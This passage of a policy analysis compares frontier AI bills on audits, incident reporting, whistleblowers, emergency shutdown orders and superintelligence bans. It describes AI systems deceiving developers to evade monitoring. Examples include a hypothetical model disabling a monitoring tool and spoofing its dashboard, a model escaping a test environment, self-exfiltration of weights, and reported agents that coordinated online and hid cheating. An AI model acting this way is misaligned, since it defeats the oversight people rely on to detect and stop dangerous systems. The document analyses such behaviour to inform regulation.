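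His prediction fits what happened in Gujarat, where auditors who depended on factories for work reported what the factories wanted. Anthropic's preference is easier to understand as a response to an administration that has treated the company erratically, since a hostile official could use licensing to exclude evaluators who reach unwelcome conclusions. A right of appeal and published reasons for refusing a license would address that risk with fewer drawbacks than dropping standards.

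### The White House accord

Companies may have outside auditors before Congress passes a law. On September 29, 2026, leading AI executives signed an accord on frontier model safety with President Trump, who had dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" earlier that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The White House then set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026).

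In early December the task force gave six developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies also agreed to form internal safety teams by the same date. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The auditors will therefore be in place a month before the standards are. Companies have less than four weeks to hire an auditor, so they will probably choose firms they already know. The accord is voluntary, so a company that hires a weak auditor or ignores a critical report would at most be breaking a promise. Still, even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act tomorrow, the first IVO assessments under it could be two years away. Auditors who start now may at least learn which records they need.

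### What an outside reviewer can find out

In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

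It matters a good deal to a regulator whether a company's models are safe because of strong safeguards or because they can't do much harm. With strong safeguards, the company might be able to release a somewhat more capable model with confidence. In the second case, each improvement weakens the argument for safety, so the next model needs a fresh review.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and concluded from them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders could not have discovered this from the published report, which is a strong argument for giving assessors a legal right to unredacted records.

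METR could establish much less on the central question. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher. A favorable review under those conditions is only modest evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that a review would catch the problem half the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean review, the chance would still be about 5% (0.05 ÷ 0.95).

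In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposes four levels of assurance to show how much confidence a clean audit justifies. The lowest involves a short audit of a particular system, while the highest requires continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

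The FRONTIER Act has no such scale. An IVO must describe its methods and the limits on its access, but two favorable reports could rest on very different amounts of evidence. The Under Secretary could require each report to state its level of assurance and demand higher levels for more capable models. For the most capable ones, that might require checks that nobody yet knows how to perform.

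## Incident reports and whistleblower protection

Frontier AI laws also require developers to tell the government about critical safety incidents, because a yearly audit can miss problems that start after the auditor leaves. Some of these laws protect employees who report a danger that their company has kept secret.

### Which events count

The July text of the FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) and the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* use the same four headings but add a condition to the first and third.

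| Event | FRONTIER Act, July text | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to model weights | Yes | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Yes, if it is a serious security breach |
| A catastrophic risk causes actual harm | Yes | Yes | Yes, and much smaller harms count too |
| The developer loses control of a model | Yes | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Only if it leads to serious harm or a serious security breach |
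| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as the FRONTIER Act | Not by itself |

California does not require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights until someone is hurt as a result. This is a flaw, because a warning is most useful in the first days after a theft. The developer might also never learn that an injury involved the stolen copy, since the thieves would be unlikely to disclose it.

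The clause on deception is nearly identical in all three American texts. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior. The deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer makes the first judgment about whether it does, so a company that doesn't want to file a report can usually argue that a particular deception was minor.

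Obernolte and Trahan added the clause on deception in July. Their June draft lacked it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but already covered thefts and losses of control that hurt nobody.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't define loss of control. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored it, apparently thinks the term covers a model's escape from a test environment. In a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, she called that July's escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". A company could argue that it never lost control of an escaped model if it could still switch the model off. One sentence in the definition would settle whether such escapes count.

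The EU's AI Act defines reportable incidents by the harm they cause, which can be a single death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental rights. The code of practice adds serious security breaches, including a model copying its own weights to another computer. A chatbot that contributed to one person's death could be a reportable incident in Europe, but it would fall far below the American threshold for catastrophe.

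### How long a developer has

| Law or bill | Usual deadline | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days from discovering the incident | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 24 hours, as in SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | – |
| Great American AI Act draft | 15 days from discovery | 24 hours, as in SB 53 |
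| FRONTIER Act, July text | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 24 hours, as in SB 53 |
| Warner's July 2026 bill | 30 days | 72 hours for an imminent national security threat |
| EU code of practice | Up to 15 days from learning that the model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death |

Warner's bill allows the most time, and its U.S. Senate text lists tracking AI incidents as one of its purposes. The extra time suits a database of past incidents better than an emergency response.

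In California, New York, the FRONTIER Act and the EU code, the reporting period begins when the developer learns something, so a developer that takes a month to notice an incident has not missed a deadline. The rules differ in what the developer must learn. Under California's SB 53, it must discover the incident, and a company could argue that it had discovered only some odd log entries and was still investigating. Under the reasonable-belief standard, the period begins once the developer has enough evidence to reasonably believe an incident occurred, even if nobody has formally concluded that one did.

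The New York Legislature's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) is slightly ambiguous because it gives two starting points for the reporting deadline, joined by "or", without saying that the earlier one applies. A company could claim the later one, but a court would probably reject that reading because it would make the reasonable-belief test pointless.

The first report can be brief and developers can amend it later, so they don't have to finish investigating a complicated failure within three days. California asks for the date, a short description of the event, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The deadline seems manageable, since European companies already have to report most personal data breaches within 72 hours.

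California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and New York's to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The FRONTIER Act would send them to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, with copies to any state attorney general who signs up. In cases with a 24-hour deadline, the developer must alert the police or, in California and New York, another suitable authority.

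All frontier developers must report incidents, including those too small to need a published safety plan. But in both states only large developers can be fined for failing to report, so a well-funded company with little revenue can't be fined if it doesn't.

### One incident under each law

Suppose a company called Cedar, with $2 billion in annual revenue, is using an unreleased frontier model to write code. On March 1, 2027, the model disables a tool that monitors its work. An engineer notices on March 5. Nobody has been harmed.

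Cedar's obligations depend first on how the model shut the tool down. If the model did so openly because the tool was slowing a task, it deceived nobody, and neither California nor New York would require an incident report. Under the FRONTIER Act, Cedar would still have to decide whether it had lost control of the model.

Now suppose the model also made the tool's dashboard show a normal signal. That looks like deception, and if Cedar accepts on March 5 that it shows materially increased catastrophic risk, the deadlines are:

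- New York must hear by March 8.
- The Under Secretary would also have to hear by March 8, if the FRONTIER Act were in force.
- California must hear by March 20.
- The EU would probably receive no incident report, because there was no serious harm and the weights stayed where they were. Cedar might have to revise its safety report on the model if the episode undermined its case that the risk was acceptable.

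Cedar could instead conclude that the model was only trying to finish its task and that the risk had not materially increased. It would then file no report under the deception clause. Officials might still learn of the episode from the summaries of internal-use risk assessments that large developers send to both states, normally every three months. But the episode wouldn't appear in the summary if Cedar had left it out of its own assessment.

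Even if a company reports an incident promptly, any other developer using the same flawed monitoring tool might not hear about it. California and New York let officials pass reports to other parts of government, but neither law provides for warning other developers. An agency that receives a report like Cedar's should be able to share the technical lesson without naming the company.

Officials would also have trouble checking Cedar's account. The July FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to review every developer's report but does not let the Under Secretary subpoena records or question staff. If Cedar were in the top tier, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment from Cedar's independent verification organization. For a smaller company, the government would have to rely largely on what it chose to disclose.

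### Near misses and incidents the company should have noticed

Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would close some of these gaps. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Trahan says developers would have to report near misses as well as critical safety incidents. Her November 19 summary of the revised bill also covers incidents that a developer should have known about.

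One example of a near miss is a firewall blocking a model's attempt to copy its weights to an outside server. The July text wouldn't clearly cover this because no weights left the company, even though the attempt reveals as much about the model's behavior as a successful one would.

Reporting near misses also gives regulators much earlier warning. If a control stops 98% of a model's attempts to get around it, a regulator that hears only about successful attempts will get its first report after an average of 50 attempts. There is a 36% chance (0.98^50) that the first 50 attempts will produce no report.

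The difficulty is the number of reports. A company running thousands of AI agents may block many small violations every day, and the Under Secretary would have to review each one reported. Developers could send minor cases in monthly batches and report promptly only when a single remaining safeguard had prevented an incident.

Companies may also look less carefully for problems if everything they find creates paperwork or legal trouble. American aviation has dealt with this since 1976 through a reporting program run by NASA. Pilots who report their own unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty. An AI law could similarly reduce fines for developers that promptly report their own near misses, while keeping full penalties for concealment.

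The "should have known" standard addresses companies that don't look for incidents. Suppose Cedar's monitoring tool had sent an alert on March 1 and nobody read it. Under the July text, the reporting period would still start on March 5. If the revised bill started the period when Cedar should have known, the report would have been due on March 4, a day before the engineer noticed anything.

Starting the reporting deadline when developers should have known about an incident gives them a reason to pay for good monitoring, whereas a deadline that starts only when they actually know slightly favors those with bad monitoring. But in hindsight, the one alert among 10,000 that mattered looks obvious, so the regulator would need to judge a company by what competent monitoring would have caught at the time.

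### The public record so far

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but California doesn't have to publish anything about incident reports until January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services will begin issuing a yearly summary of anonymized, combined information. There is no official public count for most of the law's first year, so a lack of published incidents is not evidence that companies have reported none.

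The public can't get the reports through records requests. They go instead to state legislators and Newsom, possibly with redactions for what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). New York also exempts them from disclosure. Its first summary is due in January 2028, as is the first under the FRONTIER Act. The public might therefore first read about Cedar's incident ten months after it happened, in a summary that doesn't name Cedar.

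Some secrecy is sensible because a report may describe a weakness that the company hasn't fixed, but that reason usually weakens within months. Publishing each report after a delay, with any details that are still dangerous removed, would let researchers study what went wrong. A yearly total of incidents is of little use to them, particularly if there were only two or three.

### What employees asked for

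In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, mostly from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed. The signers pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism about risks, to support a culture of open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. Its most controversial request was that companies not punish employees who disclose confidential information about risks to the public after other channels have failed.

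Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a covered employee from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's safety rules. The developer also may not punish the employee for reporting. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the information shows such a danger or violation.

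Large developers must give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, send monthly updates on the investigation to the employee who made the report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. They don't have to share a report with a director or officer whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

The law also helps employees in court. If an engineer shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can ask a judge for a temporary order during the case, and the court can make the company pay her legal fees if she wins.

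The main limit is California's definition of a covered employee, which includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If a member of Cedar's safety team thought the company was wrong not to report the disabled tool, she could go to the attorney general under these rules. A programmer on another team who found the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. Outside contractors, who do much of the testing, are not employees.

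SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect an employee who goes to a journalist, so it doesn't go as far as the letter's last request. Legislators have some reason for caution, because a public disclosure could include instructions for getting past a safeguard. But if officials ignore a warning, the law gives the employee no other protected way to report it. Protecting reports to an independent expert body would help without making the details public.

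The rewritten RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. New York's general labor law partly fills the gap by protecting employees of any company who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers contractors, so a contract programmer might be better protected in New York than in California.

### Protection in the federal bills

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have barred AI companies from retaliating against employees who lawfully reported violations of federal AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Unlike the laws in California and Illinois, it did not require companies to tell employees about their rights or provide an anonymous internal channel.

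The July FRONTIER Act left out whistleblower protections. It would let any member of the public, including an employee of Cedar, report an incident confidentially to the Under Secretary. But if her managers worked out that she had reported them, the Act would not bar them from firing her. Officials would have to review developers' reports, but only "may" review those from the public, including hers.

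A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect whistleblowers more broadly. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and Obernolte backed a companion bill in the House. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports of serious dangers to public safety even where no law had been broken. The federal government currently has so few AI safety rules that a company could create such a danger without violating any of them. Adding the bill's text to the FRONTIER Act would give the incident-reporting system a second source of information when a company decides that an event doesn't qualify as an incident.

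## Powers to stop a dangerous model

An incident report or a whistleblower can alert the government to a dangerous model, but stopping the model requires a developer with the technical means to shut it down and an official or judge with the legal power to order the shutdown. The main bills often provide only one of these.

### Shutdown duties and shutdown orders

SB 1047 would have required a developer to have the technical means to carry out a "full shutdown" before training began. This meant being able to stop the training run, the model and every modified version under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, but the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

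Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Commerce Secretary could order a company to suspend a model, but the company would have no duty to prepare for such an order. Switching off a model is easy if it runs in a single data center, but much harder if it runs the company's own software agents on thousands of machines, cloud partners host copies, and hospitals have built it into their systems. An order must include a timeline for compliance, so the Secretary could allow extra time, but a company that had rehearsed a shutdown would be much quicker.

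The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). If a system threatened a catastrophe, the bill would also let the Homeland Security Department, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, order the company to act immediately.

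None of these measures works on weights that the developer has already published. SB 1047's duty covered only copies the developer controlled. A FRONTIER Act order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and joined them in the suspended activity, so someone running a downloaded copy independently of them could continue.

The order would also apply to fine-tuned versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer couldn't relaunch it under another name. But the order wouldn't cover a model trained on those outputs if the developer had finished it before the order. If that model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the Secretary probably couldn't suspend it separately either.

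The power is therefore most useful before a model's weights are published. An order can restrict particular ways of accessing a model, so the Secretary could let a company sell access through its own servers while forbidding it to release the weights.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the July text, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office published, applies when a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The possible harm must meet the bill's usual threshold for a catastrophe. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the parts of the bill with real force apply only at this level.

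The definition leaves open how soon the harm must be expected. A model that could already help someone build a weapon poses a present risk even if nobody is planning an attack, so on a literal reading the Secretary could act. But almost any catastrophic risk from a model in use would then count as imminent, so the word would add very little. Courts try to give every word of a statute some effect, so a judge might look for signs that an attack was close.

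The bill also excludes some risks, so a developer could defend itself by showing that its model's answers contained only information that was publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It could not rely on a rival's chatbot giving the same answers.

A very large developer's independent verification organization (IVO) must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of determining that the risk exists. An IVO reluctant to upset its client could therefore delay a referral for weeks by describing its concerns as preliminary. The Secretary can also act without a referral, which matters for smaller developers that have no IVO.

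An order can suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use, in whole or in part. It can apply only to certain customers or purposes, or only while a specified safeguard is missing. For example, the Secretary could stop a model from answering advanced virology questions for anyone except vetted laboratories, without restricting its other uses.

The process starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of the risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent. The latest dates are:

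| Days after the provisional order | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect when the developer receives it |
| 3 | Congress must have a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for a decision, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

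A developer can shorten the provisional order by requesting a hearing early, because the order also lapses seven days after the decision. If the developer requests a hearing on day 1 and gets a decision on day 31, the Secretary has until day 38 to issue a final order.

A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. If the department has published relevant testing methods, the Secretary must apply them and attach the results. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding for each renewal. The Secretary must lift an order once the danger has passed. If a developer asks for an order to be lifted, the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

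At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer the information behind it. But an officer chosen by the Secretary may preside, so the developer is appealing to the department that issued the order.

A developer can go to court only after a final order, unless it is making a constitutional claim. The federal district court in Washington, DC, then has 10 days to set a schedule, and the order normally stays in force during the case. The judge can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful, so a reasonable order stands even if the judge would not have issued it. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, apparently no court would review the evidence for it.

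### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Under Anthropic's leaked draft, a judge would decide from the start whether to block a model. As Hashim describes it, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public.

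Anthropic's draft sets a threshold of harm close to the FRONTIER Act's. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the draft uses the same figures for casualties and damage, and the risk must be foreseeable and imminent. The two texts differ much more in who must be convinced of the risk. If experts disagree about whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work, the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act on the more cautious view, while Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a judge who may never have seen a model evaluation.

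Nathan Calvin of the safety group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objects that it directs the court to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. A judge could hardly ignore the second harm, since the department must prove the danger to get an order. But the developer's lawyers could still quote a list that mentions only the harm of blocking. Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make court restrictions on a model harder to get than they are now, partly because it limits what state courts could do.

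Charlie Bullock predicts that self-certified evaluators would compete to be undemanding. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, adds in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that the evaluator a company chooses would probably be the government's only source of information inside that company. If both are right, the department would often go to court with weak evidence and face a judge with no duty to defer to it.

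Mowshowitz wants the government to take down a dangerous model before arguing about it, because some AI disasters can't be reversed. He accuses Anthropic of putting its business interests first.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied for the company in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. Cimino said the aim was to let the department ask a court, with the backing of an evaluator's assessment, to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. He wanted courts to act quickly, as they can over dangerous workplaces and chemicals. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but the standard of proof shouldn't be so high that nobody ever used the power. He also said the draft left the government's other national security powers in place.

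American workplace safety inspectors need a court order to close a dangerous site, which supports Anthropic's choice of a judge. But Mowshowitz points out that the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. That works only if the judge will accept limited evidence for a few days, and requiring the government to prove a detailed case without any deference would make such an order harder to get.

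Cimino promised changes to the draft's language on state law, including a clearer role for states in regulating a company's ability to shut down its models. He offered only to discuss the standard for blocking a model further. He said that the harm threshold came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported the promised revision four days after the leak.

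Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in an early December post to Bullock, who had written that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about safety laws but that people should now judge the company by its actions. According to the Chinese news report *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (凤凰网, 2026), Amodei described the leaked text as an attempt to turn Anthropic's policy framework into legislative language at the request of some congressional offices. He said it was not even a first draft of a complete bill.

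Amodei took responsibility for making the text look like a finished bill and for writing its override of state law too broadly. He wrote that he had not read it himself because it was not a serious push to pass a bill, and that for a real one he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington. 凤凰网's account does not list the standard for blocking a model among the mistakes he acknowledged.

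His explanation makes the draft look careless rather than cynical, but it doesn't remove the critics' concern. Congressional staff often start from text someone else wrote, and a leading developer's wording influences them whether or not its chief executive has read it. Mowshowitz argues that a company that circulates a bill shows Congress what it would accept.

### The fear of arbitrary orders

Hashim thinks the draft came from a company trying to protect itself after being targeted by a "capricious executive branch". Mowshowitz takes the danger of abuse seriously, especially through threats. He notes that the government has already taken down one model, Anthropic's Fable 5, without a formal procedure, and argued about it only afterward. He thinks this permanently damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology.

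Without issuing any order, a Secretary who disliked a company's politics could mention a possible suspension on the phone and get a concession on something unrelated. A 45-day suspension of everything it sells would cost a company with $20 billion in annual sales about $2.5 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would know that it probably couldn't reach a judge for weeks.

The Act does include some protection. The Secretary must send each order to Congress and can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity on the same facts. Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue immediately over any other restriction imposed for that reason. Officials might avoid this rule by giving another reason, such as export control, so a court would have to decide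 whether the stated reason was the real one.

Anthropic's fear is reasonable, but making the government win in court before it can act could leave a dangerous model running during the case. Congress could instead let an order take effect at once and give the developer a hearing before a judge within a week. The government would have to justify the order quickly, and the model would be off in the meantime. This is close to what Mowshowitz proposes, and it would require only a modest change to section 8.

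### Dangers that are serious but not imminent

The SAFE AI Act would also give the government what Rep. Sara Jacobs's office calls "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Her office promises due process, but its announcement doesn't say whether a developer would get a hearing before or after the order. Because the bill would place government evaluators inside the companies, officials should learn of a danger without waiting for a private assessor to refer it.

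Trahan's November 2026 revision of the FRONTIER Act adds corrective orders, which would let the government require corrections before a danger becomes imminent. The July text gives the government no clear power to require the corrections an IVO recommends, unless the Under Secretary creates one by regulation.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, also argues that the government must always keep its own authority to act, while accepting that government-approved private assessors could eventually take over much of the checking.

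### One finding under four designs

Suppose Dogwood, a developer with $20 billion in annual sales, runs a model on its own servers. An evaluator concludes that the model could probably help a novice build a biological weapon and that its filters are easy to bypass. Nobody knows of any planned attack.

| Design | Who must show what | How soon a stop could come |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Secretary makes a preliminary determination of a present or impending risk, then supports it with adequate evidence if Dogwood asks for a hearing | The day the Secretary hears of it |
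| Anthropic's draft | Commerce persuades a judge that the risk is foreseeable and imminent | Days if the judge grants a temporary order, otherwise probably weeks or months |
| SAFE AI Act | The government shows a serious and immediate danger | Quickly, unless a hearing must come first |
| Corrective order in the revised FRONTIER Act | The government shows a danger that need not be imminent | By whatever deadline the order sets for the repair |

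In an invented example, the evaluator is 60% sure that the model's help is real. If it is, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will use it within 45 days for an attack that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss from waiting is 0.6 × 0.001 × $1 trillion = $600 million. That is less than the $2.5 billion in sales that Dogwood would lose if the whole model went offline. But if advanced biology brings in 2% of those sales, suspending only that part would cost about $50 million, a twelfth of the expected loss.

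Given these figures, the best response is a fast, narrow order, which section 8 allows. The Secretary could issue one within hours if the evaluator's finding counts as a present risk. If the Secretary or the department's lawyers thought "imminent" required evidence of a planned attack, the model would stay online while Dogwood and its IVO exchanged reports. The opposite mistake would be a full suspension that the evidence doesn't justify. Dogwood could then lose the whole $2.5 billion before any judge reviewed the order.

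Anthropic's draft makes a wrongful suspension much less likely. Dogwood could prove its lost sales from its accounts, while the department could show only that the model probably had a dangerous capability, and would have no suspect. A judge with no duty to defer to the department might well refuse to call the danger imminent. The department could return later with better evidence, but the best evidence would be an actual plot, which investigators might not discover in time.

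The SAFE AI Act's requirement of "immediate" danger raises the same difficulty. Officials inside Dogwood might know about the weak filters before anyone else and still have to wait until the danger is immediate to use the emergency power. If they read "immediate" broadly, they could act about as fast as under section 8, with the same risk of a mistaken order.

A corrective order fits this case best because the government wouldn't have to claim that an attack was near. It could give Dogwood two weeks to fix the filters, or require the company to limit biology questions to vetted laboratories until the filters were fixed. The model might remain open to misuse during those two weeks, so the government would still need an emergency power in case someone tried to exploit the weakness. The lower standard of proof would make corrective orders more common, and a hostile regulator could wear a company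 down with a series of small demands. Corrective orders therefore need a written basis and a prompt appeal at least as much as emergency orders do.

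## Bans on superintelligence and caps on training

Until a ban on superintelligence is lifted, no safety plan, test result or audit can make a forbidden system lawful. By contrast, a developer can get a license by showing that its model is safe enough, and can get a corrective order lifted by fixing the model's filters.

### The 2025 statement and its two conditions

The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that this will be done safely and controllably.

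Besides Hinton, Bengio and Russell, the signers included four more Nobel laureates and two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). The Center for AI Safety reported an early total of over 50,000 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute has since counted more than 71,000.

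The statement does not specify who would decide that the conditions had been met. Researchers who doubt the danger, such as LeCun, would presumably not block a scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe. Only the worried researchers would need convincing, so in practice the scientific condition comes close to giving Hinton, Bengio and those who agree with them a veto.

In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published the same week, 64% wanted work on superhuman AI either banned outright or suspended until it was proven safe. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that only 5% supported the status quo. The institute campaigns for a ban, which may have influenced its choice of questions.

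In March 2026, a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) that would have halted construction of AI data centers quoted the statement in its findings and credited it to Hinton, Bengio and other technology leaders. Six months later, Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence.

### What the Sanders–Casar bill forbids

The text of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, published on 23 September 2026, would make it illegal to build or deploy superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the Act defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers a system that exceeds "human cognitive performance" in most domains or tasks, and the second covers a system that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

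The sponsors had described a wider ban three weeks earlier. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the plan, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The later version dropped "match", which would allow a system about as capable as a person.

The bill's ban would be permanent, whereas the statement calls for one that could end. Congress could repeal the law, but a company could not get the ban lifted by producing a scientific consensus. A researcher could therefore sign the statement and oppose the bill without contradiction.

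Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, and modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign for the government to monitor.

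Read strictly, the ban could outlaw models already in use. Anthropic's 2025 trial found that a model helped volunteers plan a biological weapon. Axios reported that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating. The sponsors' summary suggests a softer reading for at least some abilities, because officials would supervise the removal of dangerous ones, such as getting around shutdown commands. For superintelligence itself, they would supervise its destruction.

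Besides its permanent ban, the bill would pause development of "advanced" AI, defined as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The EU uses the same threshold for stricter duties, and Epoch AI had listed 33 models above it by mid-2025. The pause would start immediately and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

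The main weakness of the pause is that politicians could manipulate when it ends. A president who wanted to prolong it could leave posts in the department empty. A Congress that disliked the department could refuse to fund it, which would prolong a pause that many of those legislators opposed. A president who wanted to end the pause could staff the department with allies and have them write undemanding rules within weeks. A fixed end date, with a vote to extend it, would be harder to manipulate.

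People who try to violate or get around the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare these prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. On the summary's wording, an engineer could be imprisoned for secretly continuing a training run past 10^25 operations during the pause, even if the model was not superintelligent.

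*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, relies on the companies' own promises. Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology exceeded their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. A promise to stop in an emergency is of little use if the company learns of the emergency too late, and the announcement notes that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had reached the internet and were coordinating with one another.

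Some employees of AI companies support the bill, even though it could close their employers. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence might turn out either very well or very badly and objects to "playing such games" with it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Neither has the standing of Hinton or Bengio. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, but their signatures are not endorsements of a permanent ban.

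### Two designs that cap computing

A ban defined by what a system can do relies on capability tests, which find a forbidden ability only once the dangerous system is already running. The more technical proposals therefore forbid the use of very large amounts of computing power.

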